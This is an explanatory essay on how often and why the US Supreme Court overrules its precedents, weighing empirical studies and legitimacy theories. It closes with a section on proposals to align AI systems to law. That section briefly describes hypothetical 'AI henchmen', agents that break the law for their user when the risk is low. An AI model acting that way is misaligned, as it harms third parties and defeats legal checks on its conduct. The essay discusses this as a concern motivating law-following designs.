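Pew Research Center reported in *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* that 236 of the Court's 29,202 rulings through the 2024 term, or 0.8 percent, overturned an earlier decision. For the 2005 to 2024 terms, the figure was 21 of 1,471, or 1.4 percent. Pew based its counts on the table of overruled decisions in the Constitution Annotated, the Library of Congress's reference work on constitutional law. The counts exclude *Slaughter* and the party spending case, which came a term later. Some rulings overturned several precedents, so Pew's figures on the age of overturned decisions cover 292 decisions.

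On average, those decisions had lasted 29 years. Justices serve for about two decades, so few of the original justices usually remain by then, and comparing the votes almost always points to replacement as the cause, as it did for *Wilko*. New justices have arrived about once every two years since 1790, so nearly every overruling comes soon after an appointment, even if the appointment had nothing to do with it. The 71 decisions that the Court overturned within about ten years, including *Hepburn*, *Gobitis* and *Booth*, are better evidence because many of the original justices were still on the Court.

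Pew also found that criminal procedure accounts for 11 percent of the Court's rulings but 27 percent of those that overturned a precedent. That fits Rehnquist's view in *Payne* that precedents about procedure deserve less protection.

### Rates under each Chief Justice

The newsletter article *How Often Does the Supreme Court Overturn Precedent?* (Wake Up To Politics, 2026) reports a 2024 study that counted overruled precedents per term. SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, has calculated overrulings as a share of decisions. It also gives the average number of majority opinions in argued cases for the last three Chief Justices.

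| Chief Justice | Precedents overruled per term | Majority opinions per term | Overrulings as a share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinson (1946–1953) | – | – | 1.7% |
| Warren (1953–1969) | 3.1 | – | 2.6% |
| Burger (1969–1986) | 3.4 | 131.5 | 2.3% |
| Rehnquist (1986–2005) | 2.4 | 94.8 | 2.4% |
| Roberts (from 2005) | 1.6 | 65.6 | 2.2% |

The Court now overrules half as many precedents per term as it did in the Burger years, mostly because it hears half as many cases. The share of its cases that overrule a precedent has barely changed.

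The overruling rate varied somewhat within each period. From 2017, when Gorsuch joined, to 2024, the Roberts Court overruled 2.2 precedents per term. Assuming 65.6 opinions a term, that would be 3.4 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the Roberts Court as a whole. The recent percentage is probably higher, because the Court has heard fewer cases than that in recent terms. But The Volokh Conspiracy's *Still the Stare Decisis Court (At Least For Now)* (2025), a law professor's blog post, found no increase under the six-justice conservative majority, which dates from Barrett's appointment in 2020. Both findings can be right if the rise came mainly before she arrived. The numbers are also small enough for one case to affect the average. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the Court overturned two precedents when it required unanimous juries in state criminal trials, and the majority included Ginsburg,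 Breyer and Sotomayor.

A much larger jump followed Felix Frankfurter's retirement just before the 1962 term. Frankfurter was a leading advocate of judicial restraint and had dissented in *Mapp*. According to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, the Warren Court had overruled precedents more slowly than the Court before it until he retired. It then overruled precedents six times in the 1962 term, six times in the next, and 24 times from the 1965 through 1968 terms. The timing suggests that the change in membership had an effect, but Frankfurter's departure cannot account for every case, since *Gideon*, decided in the 1962 term, was unanimous.

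Some people suspect that the Roberts Court overrules fewer precedents but more important ones. The Volokh Conspiracy found that the precedents it overturned were 38 years old on average, close to the 39 years under Rehnquist and 35 under Burger but well above the 22 under Warren. A study reported by Wake Up To Politics measured importance by whether the New York Times put the overruling on its front page, which it did for 41 percent of the Roberts Court's overrulings, 42 percent of Rehnquist's, 28 percent of Burger's and 61 percent of Warren's. This measure is crude because it gives *Dobbs* the same weight as any other front-page overruling.

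### Do the justices' views explain the overrulings?

In a 1995 book, the political scientists Brenner and Spaeth examined the decisions from 1946 to 1992 in which the Court formally altered a precedent. They listed 154 overruled decisions, about three per term, and concluded that the individual justices' ideologies explained their votes.

The main weakness of this approach is that it leaves out the precedents that survived. Epstein, Landes and Liptak (2015), in *The Decision to Depart (or Not) from Constitutional Precedent*, point out that a justice who nearly always joins the majority when the Court overrules may also join it when the Court refuses to. Looking only at the overrulings makes that justice seem hostile to precedent. Without surviving precedents for comparison, researchers also cannot tell whether the Court overruled a precedent because of new justices, the precedent's age or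 its narrow majority.

Schultz and Bourgault (2025) found that Republican appointees on the Roberts Court voted to reject constitutional precedents far more often than Democratic appointees did. This is partly because a conservative majority has more reason to reconsider decisions that liberals value. In *Garcia*, the liberal justices voted to overrule a precedent that conservatives valued.

In *Majority Rule or Minority Will* (1999), Harold Spaeth and Jeffrey Segal reasoned that if stare decisis has much force, a justice who dissents from a precedent should accept it when the same issue returns. Empirical SCOTUS's *Precedent* (2020) summarizes their results for 15 justices, none of whom voted for the precedent over their own earlier dissent more than a third of the time. White's vote in *Gathers* and Roberts's in *June Medical* were therefore unusual.

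Spaeth and Segal followed the same justices from case to case, so changes in membership could not affect their result. The result still matters for appointments because, if dissenters rarely give way, a 5–4 precedent depends on who replaces the five justices in the majority. But the test concerns the justices with the strongest objections, in disputes that kept returning to the Court. It does not capture a justice who quietly accepts a precedent and votes not to hear further challenges to it.

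#### Measuring the distance between a precedent and the Court

Spriggs and Hansford (2002), in *Explaining the Overruling of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, included the survivors. They followed 5,971 decisions from the 1946 to 1995 terms, 97 of which the Court overruled in that period. For each year they estimated the risk that the Court would overrule a precedent that had lasted until then. In simplified form, the risk is

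*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

where *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline risk for a precedent that is *t* years old, each *x* is a feature of the precedent or the current Court, and each *b* is the strength of that feature's effect. Raising *x*₁ by one multiplies the risk by exp(*b*₁).

Spriggs and Hansford measured each justice's ideology by the percentage of liberal votes the justice cast in each area of law over a whole career. They defined ideological distance as the gap between the median justice in the precedent's majority and the median justice on the current Court. Because a justice's score in an area never changes, this distance can change only when a justice leaves or joins the Court. It therefore does not reflect a sitting justice's change of view, such as Blackmun's between *Usery* and *Garcia*.

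| Feature | Change in yearly risk of overruling |
|---|---|
| Each point of ideological distance | +4.4% |
| Each later decision that distinguished, limited or criticized the precedent | +57.4% |
| Majority of one vote | +53.6% |
| Unanimous decision | −46.9% |
| Each concurring opinion | +22.4% |
| Based on a statute instead of the Constitution | −48.2% |

Ten points of distance multiply the risk by 1.044¹⁰, or about 1.54, almost exactly the effect of a one-vote majority. But the starting risk is tiny. An average precedent from the 1940s had about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being overruled in its twenty-fifth year and a 97.1 percent chance of lasting fifty years. A constitutional precedent with a one-vote majority had a 77.9 percent chance of lasting fifty years if the Court gradually moved as far from it as the data allowed. If the Court didn't move but treated the same precedent negatively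 ten times, the chance was 19.6 percent.

Spriggs and Hansford concluded that legal norms affect overruling more than the justices' preferences do. Their later book, *The Politics of Precedent on the U.S. Supreme Court*, extended the data to 1999 and described precedent as both a constraint on the justices and an opportunity to pursue the outcomes they want.

Comparisons that adjust for how the Court has already treated a precedent probably understate the effect of appointments. *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Cape and Kastellec 2026) leaves earlier treatment out of its analysis because that treatment may itself result from ideological distance. In the campaign spending cases, for example, the majority that Alito's arrival created narrowed *McConnell* before overruling part of it. A model that attributes the overruling to the earlier narrowing misses part of the effect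 of Alito's appointment.

Spriggs and Hansford come closest to isolating the effect of membership changes, because their model also accounts for a precedent's age and the size of its majority. It leaves out precedents from before 1946, such as *Betts*, which the Court overruled in *Gideon*. It also treats every precedent as if the Court could overrule it in any year, although the justices seldom overrule one unless someone asks them to.

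Cape and Kastellec studied the Court's treatment of its own decisions from the 1953 to 2023 terms, using 10,867 citations that Shepard's, a commercial legal database, had classified as positive or negative. In one of their main comparisons, the chance that a citation was negative rose from 47 to 66 percent as the distance between the old majority and the current Court went from its lowest to its highest value. This estimate accounts for the precedent's age, subject and legal basis, but not for the size of its original majority. Because justices' scores can change over time, the distance reflects both changes in membership and changes in sitting justices' scores.

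Most of these negative citations distinguished a precedent, and only 190 were overrulings. The comparison covers only precedents that the Court chose to cite. When Cape and Kastellec followed every precedent from term to term, cited or not, the same measure of distance had no clear effect by itself, but it had a positive effect once they controlled for the precedent's age and the other features. They also observed that the negative share of citations had been fairly level for decades and seemed to rise after Trump's appointees joined the Court.

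#### Precedents that lawyers asked the Court to abandon

Epstein and colleagues searched the briefs in 628 cases from the 2005 to 2013 terms for requests to abandon a precedent, or warnings that an opponent was asking for this. They found 558 such challenges in 288 cases. About a quarter of the challenged precedents had been decided by one vote. The Court overruled the precedent in 22 of the 558 instances, or 3.9 percent.

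Many of the attacks had little chance of succeeding, because only 113 were open requests by a party to the case. The others came from outside groups or appeared only in an opponent's warnings. But even if all 22 overrulings had resulted from those 113 requests, four in five of the requests would still have failed.

After controlling for the precedent's age, its majority and its ideological distance from the Court, the researchers found that criticism from lower courts and lawyers predicted the justices' decisions better than whether the precedent interpreted the Constitution. That seems to contradict Spriggs and Hansford, but lawyers may expect constitutional precedents to be weaker and so attack them with worse arguments, which would lower the success rate of those attacks. The study provides less evidence about appointments because only four justices joined the Court in those years, and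 three of them mostly voted as their predecessors had.

### Precedents that survived hostile appointments

*Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) had nearly every feature that raises the risk of overruling. The Court held 5–4 that the Constitution requires police to warn suspects in custody of their rights before questioning them. Richard Nixon campaigned against the Warren Court's criminal procedure decisions in 1968, and later majorities created several exceptions to *Miranda*. By 2000, all the justices who decided the case had left the Court, and Republican presidents had appointed seven of the nine sitting justices.

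The Court nevertheless upheld *Miranda* 7–2 in *Dickerson v. United States* (2000), with Scalia and Thomas dissenting. Congress had tried in 1968 to replace the warnings requirement with a rule that admitted any voluntary confession, and a federal court of appeals had applied that statute. Rehnquist, a longtime critic of *Miranda*, wrote the opinion striking it down. He reasoned that Congress could not override a constitutional decision and that the warnings had become part of routine police work. The case is strong evidence that a precedent can survive the hostility of new justices, although the justices also had an interest in defending their authority against Congress.

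*Casey* is the other well-known survivor from that period, though it lasted only until *Dobbs*. More recently, the Court kept *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), which held that the Constitution does not usually exempt religious people from laws that apply to everyone. In *Fulton v. City of Philadelphia* (2021), a Catholic foster care agency that would not certify same-sex couples asked the Court to overrule *Smith*. Thomas, Alito and Gorsuch were willing. Barrett and Kavanaugh found the arguments against *Smith* persuasive, but Barrett wrote that she was unsure what should replace it. Law & Liberty's *John Roberts's Moderate Gambit* recounts that Roberts's opinion decided the case on a narrower ground and that all nine justices agreed the agency should win. *Smith* remained in force even though at least five justices had doubts about it.

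The 5–4 same-sex marriage decision, *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), also looked vulnerable. Trump appointees have since replaced two members of the majority, Kennedy and Ginsburg, while three of the four dissenters are still on the Court. A same-sex couple had won $100,000 in damages from Kim Davis, a Kentucky county clerk who refused them a marriage license for religious reasons. According to Religion Clause's *Supreme Court Denies Review in Same-Sex Marriage Case* (2025), Davis asked the justices whether her religious freedom was a defense and, more broadly, to overrule *Obergefell*. The Court declined to hear her appeal on November 10, 2025, without comment, as Sherman (2025) reported in *Supreme Court rejects call to overturn its decision legalizing same-sex marriage nationwide*.

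The refusal to hear Davis's case is weaker evidence than *Dickerson*, because four justices must vote to hear a case, and a refusal sets no precedent and does not indicate the Court's view of the merits. A commentator quoted in Scanlon's *Supreme Court declines Kim Davis case seeking to overturn same-sex marriage ruling* thought the petition did not squarely present the question. Still, the refusal shows that new justices who probably disagree with a precedent do not always take the first chance to reconsider it.

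### Decisions that are hard to count

All these figures depend on what counts as an overruling. According to a note to the Constitution Annotated's table *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014), readers must sometimes deduce an overruling from related cases, so any list will reflect differences of opinion. Epstein and colleagues compared the table with the Supreme Court Database and Shepard's and found that they differed. For example, the table and the database list three nineteenth-century precedents as overruled by *McDonald v. Chicago* (2010), which applied the right to bear arms to the states, while Shepard's lists the decision as only explaining them.

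Counts of overrulings can differ widely. Pew counted 21 overturning decisions in the first twenty terms of the Roberts Court, while Epstein and colleagues counted 22 overruled precedents in the first nine. Part of the gap arises because one decision can overrule several precedents. Epstein and colleagues also found that the Court departed from the attacked precedent 154 times, counting cases in which it limited, questioned, criticized or distinguished the precedent.

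#### *Lemon* and *Grutter*

In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the Court ruled 6–3 for a public high school football coach whose employer had disciplined him for praying on the field after games. Writing for the majority, Gorsuch treated the *Lemon* test as long abandoned and told judges to look to history instead. If he was right, one cannot tell which justices ended the test. On the dissenters' account, it ended in 2022, with three Trump appointees in the majority. Gorsuch also did not say whether states were still barred from supplementing the salaries of teachers at religious schools, as the Court had held in *Lemon* in 1971, so it is unclear how much of that decision was overruled.

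In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court voted 5–4 to let a law school consider race in choosing students. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it rejected the admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina, but Roberts's majority opinion did not name *Grutter* as overruled. According to Wake Up To Politics, Thomas, who agreed with the result, and Sotomayor, who dissented, both thought the Court had in effect overruled its earlier decisions.

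In *Harvard*, Alito and Barrett voted against race-conscious admissions, which their predecessors, O'Connor and Ginsburg, had voted to allow in *Grutter*. The same two seats changed sides between *Colorado II* and the party spending decision of 2026. A count of express overrulings would include the party spending case but omit *Harvard*, even though *Harvard* affected admissions at colleges across the country.

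#### *Louisiana v. Callais*

Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting practices that leave minority voters with less opportunity than others to elect representatives of their choice. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Court explained how to prove a district map does this. Among other things, challengers had to show that a minority group was large and compact enough to form a majority in a district, and that white voters usually voted together to defeat its preferred candidates.

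Louisiana created a second majority-minority congressional district to comply with Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court held, in an opinion by Alito (2026), that the map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), the Court revised the standards for Section 2 claims, significantly narrowed when they can succeed, and concluded that Section 2 had not required the second district.

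Alito denied that this meant discarding *Gingles*. In passages quoted by Wake Up To Politics, he wrote that the Court needed only to "update the framework" to match the statute's text and developments over forty years. Kagan replied in dissent that the majority "transforms it" under the guise of an update, and that it had overturned the precedents upholding Congress's approach. Critics writing for Just Security argue that the decision reduced Section 2 to a ban on intentional discrimination, which the Constitution already prohibits. If they are right, *Gingles* remains formally in force, but few of the claims it once supported can still succeed.

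Counting *Callais* as an overruling would raise another problem, because its classification would depend on which earlier decision it is compared with. None of the justices who decided *Gingles* in 1986 was still on the Court, so compared with *Gingles*, *Callais* would automatically count as replacement. But the Court had applied *Gingles* in *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), three years before *Callais*, when it ruled 5–4 against Alabama's congressional map, and its membership did not change between the two decisions. An opinion of the Court needs five votes and *Milligan* had only four dissenters, so at least one justice from the *Milligan* majority must have joined Alito's opinion in *Callais*. Compared with *Milligan*, *Callais* could therefore only be conversion. Kavanaugh had been in the *Milligan* majority, but he wrote separately that the authority to draw districts by race could not last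 indefinitely.

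## Whether reversal by new appointees is legitimate

If a change of membership made an overruling illegitimate, nearly all of the Court's constitutional overrulings would be illegitimate. Barrett, citing a count by the law professor Michael Gerhardt, noted in 2013 that only four constitutional precedents had ever been overruled without some change in the Court's composition. *Brown v. Board of Education*, *Gideon* and *Barnette* each depended on justices who had joined the Court after the decision being overruled. Few people would reject all three, so the dispute is about what a new majority needs, besides votes, to justify overruling a precedent.

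### Correcting errors

In Justice Clarence Thomas's view, a new majority may overturn a precedent as long as the precedent was wrong. He gave his reasons in *Gamble v. United States* (Thomas, 2019), a case about whether a state and the federal government may both prosecute a person for the same offense. He argued that English judges worked largely with unwritten customs, and past decisions were the best evidence of what those customs were. Federal judges mostly apply written laws, so they can check a past decision against the text. They also swear an oath to support the Constitution, not earlier judges' decisions. He concluded that a court that knowingly follows a misreading of the Constitution puts its own mistake above the document that the people ratified.

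Thomas would overrule any precedent that is "demonstrably erroneous", meaning that no permissible reading of the text supports it, however many people rely on it. He would apply the same rule to statutes. But if a text is ambiguous, he would let later justices keep an earlier Court's permissible reading even if they would have chosen another. He would also let them assume that a precedent is correct until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. In his view, the Court's usual list of considerations restrains new majorities less than his rule would, because it can justify "whatever result five Members of the Court seek to achieve".

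Justices disagree, however, about which errors are demonstrable. In *Gamble*, Neil Gorsuch, who also looks for the Constitution's original meaning, studied the same history as Thomas and reached the opposite conclusion. A critic quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Yes, The Supreme Court Should Overturn Precedent Sometimes* warned that Thomas's rule would let the Court destroy any decision that five justices disliked. The foundation, a conservative research organization, replied that Thomas had voted to keep the precedent in *Gamble*. He had doubted that precedent in 2016, and the historical evidence changed his mind, so his standard constrained him at least once. But it did not constrain Gorsuch in the same way, so the outcome under Thomas's rule can still depend on who holds the seat.

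Some who share Thomas's commitment to original meaning object that he gives no weight to stability. Law & Liberty's *Why Justice Thomas Is Wrong about Precedent* argues that rules of precedent should balance original meaning against the value of settling a question. For example, if Salmon Chase read the Constitution correctly in *Hepburn*, Thomas's rule would require the Court to strip the dollar bill of its legal tender status. Barrett (2017) acknowledged in *Originalism and Stare Decisis* that originalists have trouble justifying keeping a wrong precedent even when overruling it would be extraordinarily disruptive. Her 2013 article offered a practical answer, which depends on the question never coming before the justices. Nobody seriously challenges paper money, lower courts would dismiss the suit, and the justices choose which cases they hear.

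### Following the elections

A second defense of reversals is that the Court's reading of the Constitution should eventually follow the country's politics, because voters choose the presidents and senators who choose justices. The political scientist Robert Dahl tested a version of this idea in *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), which examined whether the Court had protected minorities against national majorities. Opinion polls did not exist for most of the Court's history, so he identified national majorities by the "lawmaking majority", his term for the members of Congress who passed a law together with the president who approved it.

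By 1957 the Court had struck down federal provisions in 78 cases. In 38 of them the law was no more than four years old, so the majority behind it was probably still in power. Of those 38 cases, 23 involved major policies, and in 17 of the 23 Congress and the president eventually got the policy they wanted. Dahl attributed this mainly to appointments. A new justice had joined every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to name about two in a four-year term.

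The process could still be slow. James McReynolds, whom Woodrow Wilson had appointed, cast one of the five votes against Wilson's child labor law in *Hammer v. Dagenhart*. Congress had enacted that law in 1916, and the Court did not accept a similar ban until *Darby*, 25 years later.

In *Understanding the Constitutional Revolution* (2001), the law professors Jack Balkin and Sanford Levinson explain changes in constitutional doctrine through judicial appointments. Parties fill the courts with people who share their constitutional views, a practice they call "partisan entrenchment", and a party that wins enough elections at the right times can change the law. Balkin and Levinson defend constitutional change based on "high politics", which concerns broad principles, but not on "low politics", which concerns which party holds power.

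People who defend reversal on this ground have a good answer to those who would keep the precedent. The justices who decided the old case also owed their seats to elections, held earlier, so refusing to overrule them keeps a past electorate's choices in force.

But the connection between a vote for president and a rule of constitutional law is weak. Dahl himself thought that an election almost never reveals which of two policies a majority prefers. He also counted only federal laws, and later political scientists who included state and local laws found that the Court has a larger independent role. *Roe*, *Mapp* and *Janus* all concerned state law or state officials.

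### How closely the Court follows the voters

New justices have arrived about every 33 months since Dahl wrote, compared with every 22 before. The eight justices who left between 2005 and 2022 had served about 28 years on average. Elections therefore affect the Court more slowly than in Dahl's day, and unevenly.

| President | Years in office | New justices |
|---|---|---|
| Nixon | 5.6 | 4 |
| Ford | 2.4 | 1 |
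| Carter | 4 | 0 |
| Reagan | 8 | 3 |
| George H. W. Bush | 4 | 2 |
| Clinton | 8 | 2 |
| George W. Bush | 8 | 2 |
| Obama | 8 | 2 |
| Trump (first term) | 4 | 3 |
| Biden | 4 | 1 |
| Trump (second term, to December 2026) | 1.9 | 0 |

Republicans held the presidency for 59 percent of this period but appointed 15 of the 20 new justices, or 75 percent. Balkin observes in *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint* that liberals have not had a working majority on the Court since 1969, although Democrats won six presidential elections since then. Deaths, timed retirements and the Senate's refusal to consider Merrick Garland contributed to this imbalance.

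The Senate further weakens the connection between public opinion and appointments to the Court. California, with about 39 million people, and Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000, each have two senators. Trump lost the national popular vote in 2016 by nearly three million votes, and senators who represented less than half of the population confirmed all three justices he appointed in that term. These appointments were lawful, and the Constitution deliberately gives small states equal votes in the Senate. But a defense of reversals that relies on public opinion has to account for the fact that presidents and Senate majorities can win under these rules without majority support.

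*Dobbs* is the clearest case of such a difference. Pew Research Center found in July 2022 that 57 percent of adults disapproved of the decision and 41 percent approved. Most of the major recent decisions, however, had majority support in a Marquette Law School poll discussed in *New Survey Data on Public Perceptions of the Supreme Court* (Somin 2026). City Journal's opinion piece *Don't Judge the Supreme Court by Its Polls* also contends that Americans generally support the Court's rulings. Dahl's thesis may hold for many decisions, but it failed for *Dobbs*, the best-known reversal of recent decades.

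### Policy choices in legal language

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth, who found that dissenters rarely give way to precedent, offered a less flattering explanation called the attitudinal model. They argued that justices vote for the policies they prefer because little prevents them from doing so. Justices serve for life, no higher court reviews their work, few want another job, and they mostly choose cases in which the law is unclear. On this view, William Rehnquist voted as he did because he was very conservative, and Thurgood Marshall because he was very liberal. Segal and Spaeth also saw the discussion of precedent in an opinion as a justification for a vote the justice would have cast anyway.

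In 1989, Segal and Albert Cover rated justices' preferences from newspaper editorials published before their confirmation, because it would be circular to measure those preferences from the votes they supposedly explain. The ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the justices' later votes in civil liberties cases, where 1 would be a perfect match. That fits the pattern in *Payne* and *Dobbs*, where the outcome changed even though the justices who sat in both the old and new cases did not change their positions.

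Barrett replied that a disagreement about legal method could produce the same pattern. Conservative justices tend to be originalists, while liberal justices tend to think that constitutional meaning evolves, so a president who chooses a justice for either method will usually get votes that look political. She cited Gerhardt's finding that, as of 1994, Hugo Black and Antonin Scalia had called for overruling more precedents than any other justices of the century. Black, a liberal, and Scalia, a conservative, both gave priority to the Constitution's text. Two justices are a small sample, but their shared willingness to overrule precedent is hard to explain by policy preferences alone.

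She also replies that if politics explains why the Court overrules a precedent, it presumably also explains why the Court set the precedent, which then deserves no special deference. The attitudinal model therefore does not support the dissenters in *Payne* and *Dobbs*, who wanted to preserve earlier decisions.

A realist can answer that a method is hardly independent of policy if presidents select it for the results it tends to produce. The White House, for example, promoted Brett Kavanaugh to business groups by citing his rulings against regulators. A realist can also accept Barrett's point about consistency and conclude that the Court has too much power, whoever sits on it. *Democratizing the Supreme Court*, a law review article, similarly urges progressives to stop complaining that the Court has become political and to ask how reform could enable democracy. It also distinguishes proposals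 to change the Court's personnel from other kinds of reform.

### Holding precedent steady

The law professor Randy Kozel also starts from disagreement among the justices but wants precedent to limit its effects. In *Settled Versus Right* (2017), he argued that the usual approach to overruling fails when the justices disagree about interpretive method. Under that approach, they ask how wrong a precedent is and how badly it was reasoned, and an originalist will answer differently from a justice who thinks the Constitution's meaning evolves. In an interview with the University of Notre Dame, Kozel said that "deference to precedent should be a way of overcoming interpretive disagreements, not reinforcing them". He would set aside the merits of the old decision and consider only questions that justices of any philosophy could answer in a principled way, such as whether lower courts can apply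 the rule. Lain's *Mostly Settled, but Right for Now* quotes his hope that legal rules can last "even as individual justices come and go".

Kozel's approach would have removed the nature of the error and the quality of the reasoning from Samuel Alito's five considerations in *Dobbs*. The dissenters disputed his account of the other three, so the majority would have had a much harder case to make.

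*Plessy v. Ferguson* is a difficult precedent for this theory, because the best reason for overruling it was that it was wrong. Staszewski, who reviewed Kozel's book, objects that the theory is not neutral, because it ranks stability and impersonality above other values. He argues that a justice who thinks a precedent does serious injustice has good grounds to reject that ranking. Lain doubts that a better doctrine would change much, since the justices' policy preferences also affect their decisions. Kozel calls his theory "second-best" and accepts that it will preserve some errors. He considers this a reasonable tradeoff for law that depends less on who is on the Court.

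Barrett reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same starting point. She defended the weak presumption in favor of constitutional precedents because it prevents any one method from winning permanently and requires a new majority to explain why its view is strong enough to justify upsetting people's plans. She argued that justices who are unsure should leave the precedent alone. She later followed this advice in *Fulton*, declining to overrule *Employment Division v. Smith* without knowing what should replace it. In her view, an overruling based on an honest disagreement about method is illegitimate only if the justices fail to give proper weight to the arguments for keeping the precedent.

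That requirement is easy to meet. The majorities in *Payne*, *Dobbs* and *Slaughter* all discussed those arguments at length, and the dissenters still thought the majority had prevailed because it had the votes. The requirement may have more effect in cases like *Fulton*, where it leads a justice to wait before overruling a precedent.

Barrett also doubted that reversals would do much harm to the Court's reputation. Americans already knew that justices had different philosophies, she wrote, and she cited Gallup polls in which a majority approved of the Court's work. Approval has since fallen sharply. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) put it at 33 percent in July 2026, the lowest in 26 years of Gallup polling. *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026) put it at 34 percent in September, with 61 percent disapproving. YouGov's *Only 31% of Americans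 approve of the Supreme Court* also found that 45 percent of Americans called the Court conservative, 25 percent moderate and 9 percent liberal.

These figures count against Barrett's optimism, but they do not show that reversals caused the decline. Approval of the Court in Gallup's polls had already dropped to 40 percent by September 2021, nine months before *Dobbs*. Americans have also lost faith in other institutions. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reported that average confidence in them was below 30 percent for the fifth year in a row.

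### The authority of statutes and of rulings

The democratic authority of law is easiest to defend for statutes, because elected legislators pass them and later legislators can repeal them. When the Court strikes down a statute, it relies on a Constitution that earlier generations ratified, as interpreted by judges whom voters chose only indirectly.

Some overrulings remove a judicial limit on legislatures, as *Knox*, *Parrish*, *Darby*, *Garcia* and *Dobbs* did. Others create one, as *Usery*, *Citizens United*, *Janus* and *Slaughter* did. Public opinion of the ruling is a separate matter. Most Americans disapproved of *Dobbs*, but an elected legislature passed the Mississippi law that it upheld. And even if most of the public likes a decision that strikes down a statute, no legislature has voted for that decision.

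The theories differ on where a ruling like *Slaughter* gets its authority. Congress gave members of the Federal Trade Commission for-cause removal protection in 1914, the Court upheld it in 1935, and new justices helped to strike it down in 2026. Under Thomas's theory, if the protection violated the Constitution, it never had any authority, and the 1935 decision could not give it any. On Balkin and Levinson's account, the 2026 ruling gets its authority from the elections of the three presidents who appointed the majority. But Congress could have repealed the protection at any time in 112 years and never did, which is more direct evidence of what elected officials wanted. Segal and Spaeth's model implies that six justices replaced Congress's policy with their own, so only the statute had democratic authority. Kozel's theory puts more weight on continuity, which lets elected officials know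 what they may do when they design an agency.

The difference between statutes and rulings is smaller when the Court interprets a statute. Congress can pass a law telling judges to defer to agencies again after *Loper Bright*, but no ordinary law can restore the commissioners' protection after *Slaughter*.

Statutes can also outlive the majorities that passed them. In April 2024 Arizona's highest court held that, after *Dobbs*, prosecutors could enforce a near-total abortion ban from 1864. A territorial legislature had passed it when women there could not vote, almost half a century before Arizona became a state. The 1864 vote gave the ban little democratic legitimacy in 2024, but the state's current legislators could repeal it, and did so within a month.

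## What an AI that defers to current law would do when a precedent falls

Several researchers want AI systems to take their rules from current law, and some also want the systems to learn their values from it. They argue mainly that legislatures and courts have a better claim to choose those rules and values than a few technology companies do. Doubts about the authority of a new majority's rulings therefore extend to these systems. The effect of an overruling on a system would depend on how its designers use the law.

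### Four proposals

*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) looks to law for help with AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Nobody can list in advance how good or bad every action would be in every situation, a problem legislators have long dealt with. Nay therefore treats public law as an up-to-date record of values that a democracy has endorsed. Statutes express the values, and court decisions show how to apply them. Ethical theories, by contrast, have no accepted procedure for settling disputes or revising the answers as attitudes change. An AI that relied on law would have "automatic syncing" with society's latest choices.

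One of Nay's examples is a ban on employment discrimination against LGBT workers, which expresses a widespread attitude against the practice. Some states had passed such bans, but the nationwide ban depended on judges, because it came from the Supreme Court's 2020 interpretation of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power, and cites research that found a sharp rise in apparently partisan behavior in the federal courts of appeals from 2018 to 2020.

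O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want less from the law in *Law-Following AI*, which concerns AI agents that could do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. A loyal agent might break the law whenever that helped its user and the risk was low. They call such agents "AI henchmen". A law-following AI would also serve its user but would refuse illegal orders and illegal means. It would not have to obey every minor rule, and could take some legal risks. The proposal matters most for government, where officials now refuse some unlawful orders partly because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, which an AI does not.

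In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the field they call legal alignment, which uses legal rules, methods of interpretation and concepts to decide how AI systems should behave. They regard compliance with law as a lower bound for safe and ethical AI, to which developers should add other safeguards. They see an advantage in having a target of alignment that is updated "automatically" as legislatures change statutes and courts reinterpret them; an overruling is one such update.

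Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, criticizes earlier writers for treating law as a way to identify wrongdoing and overlooking its use as guidance. If someone asks an AI to book a hotel room, contract and agency law can help it work out what the person wants, and criminal law rules out blackmailing the hotelier for a discount. Boeglin also thinks an AI can learn ethics from law, because courts follow precedent and their past decisions therefore offer guidance on society's ethics that "can (usually) be counted upon" in similar cases. The qualifier "usually" is needed because courts sometimes overrule their precedents. Boeglin concedes that an unelected Supreme Court is a democratic shortcoming, but thinks other sources of norms have worse ones.

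The proposals are not independent, since O'Keefe and Boeglin are two of the survey's seventeen authors. AI companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable law. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic's first constitution for its Claude models, from 2023, borrowed principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, while the 2026 revision does not incorporate such texts. In the revision, Anthropic treats the rule of law as one of many things for Claude to weigh, and says that Claude's support for checks on power need not depend on whether current law requires them.

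### Law as a constraint and law as a source of values

Law can be a constraint that limits what an AI may do, while its aims and moral views come from somewhere else, or it can be a source of values that teaches the AI what is good or bad. O'Keefe and colleagues propose using law as a constraint and leave room for an agent to do its own moral reasoning. Nay and Boeglin go further and use law as a source of values, though both leave some room for other ethical guidance.

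Suppose a school district had used an AI in 1941 to write its discipline rules. *Gobitis* allowed the district to expel children who refused to salute the flag. An AI constrained by law could have written that rule, but after *Barnette* in 1943 it would have had to refuse. Its view of whether the rule was cruel could have stayed the same throughout. An AI that took its values from law might have learned in 1940 that national unity justified forcing a child to salute, and in 1943 that it did not. It would have changed its advice even on questions the Court had not decided, such as whether a private summer camp should require the salute.

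An overruling changes what an AI constrained by law may do in the situations the ruling covers. If an AI instead learns its values from law, the overruling can change the moral view behind all its advice.

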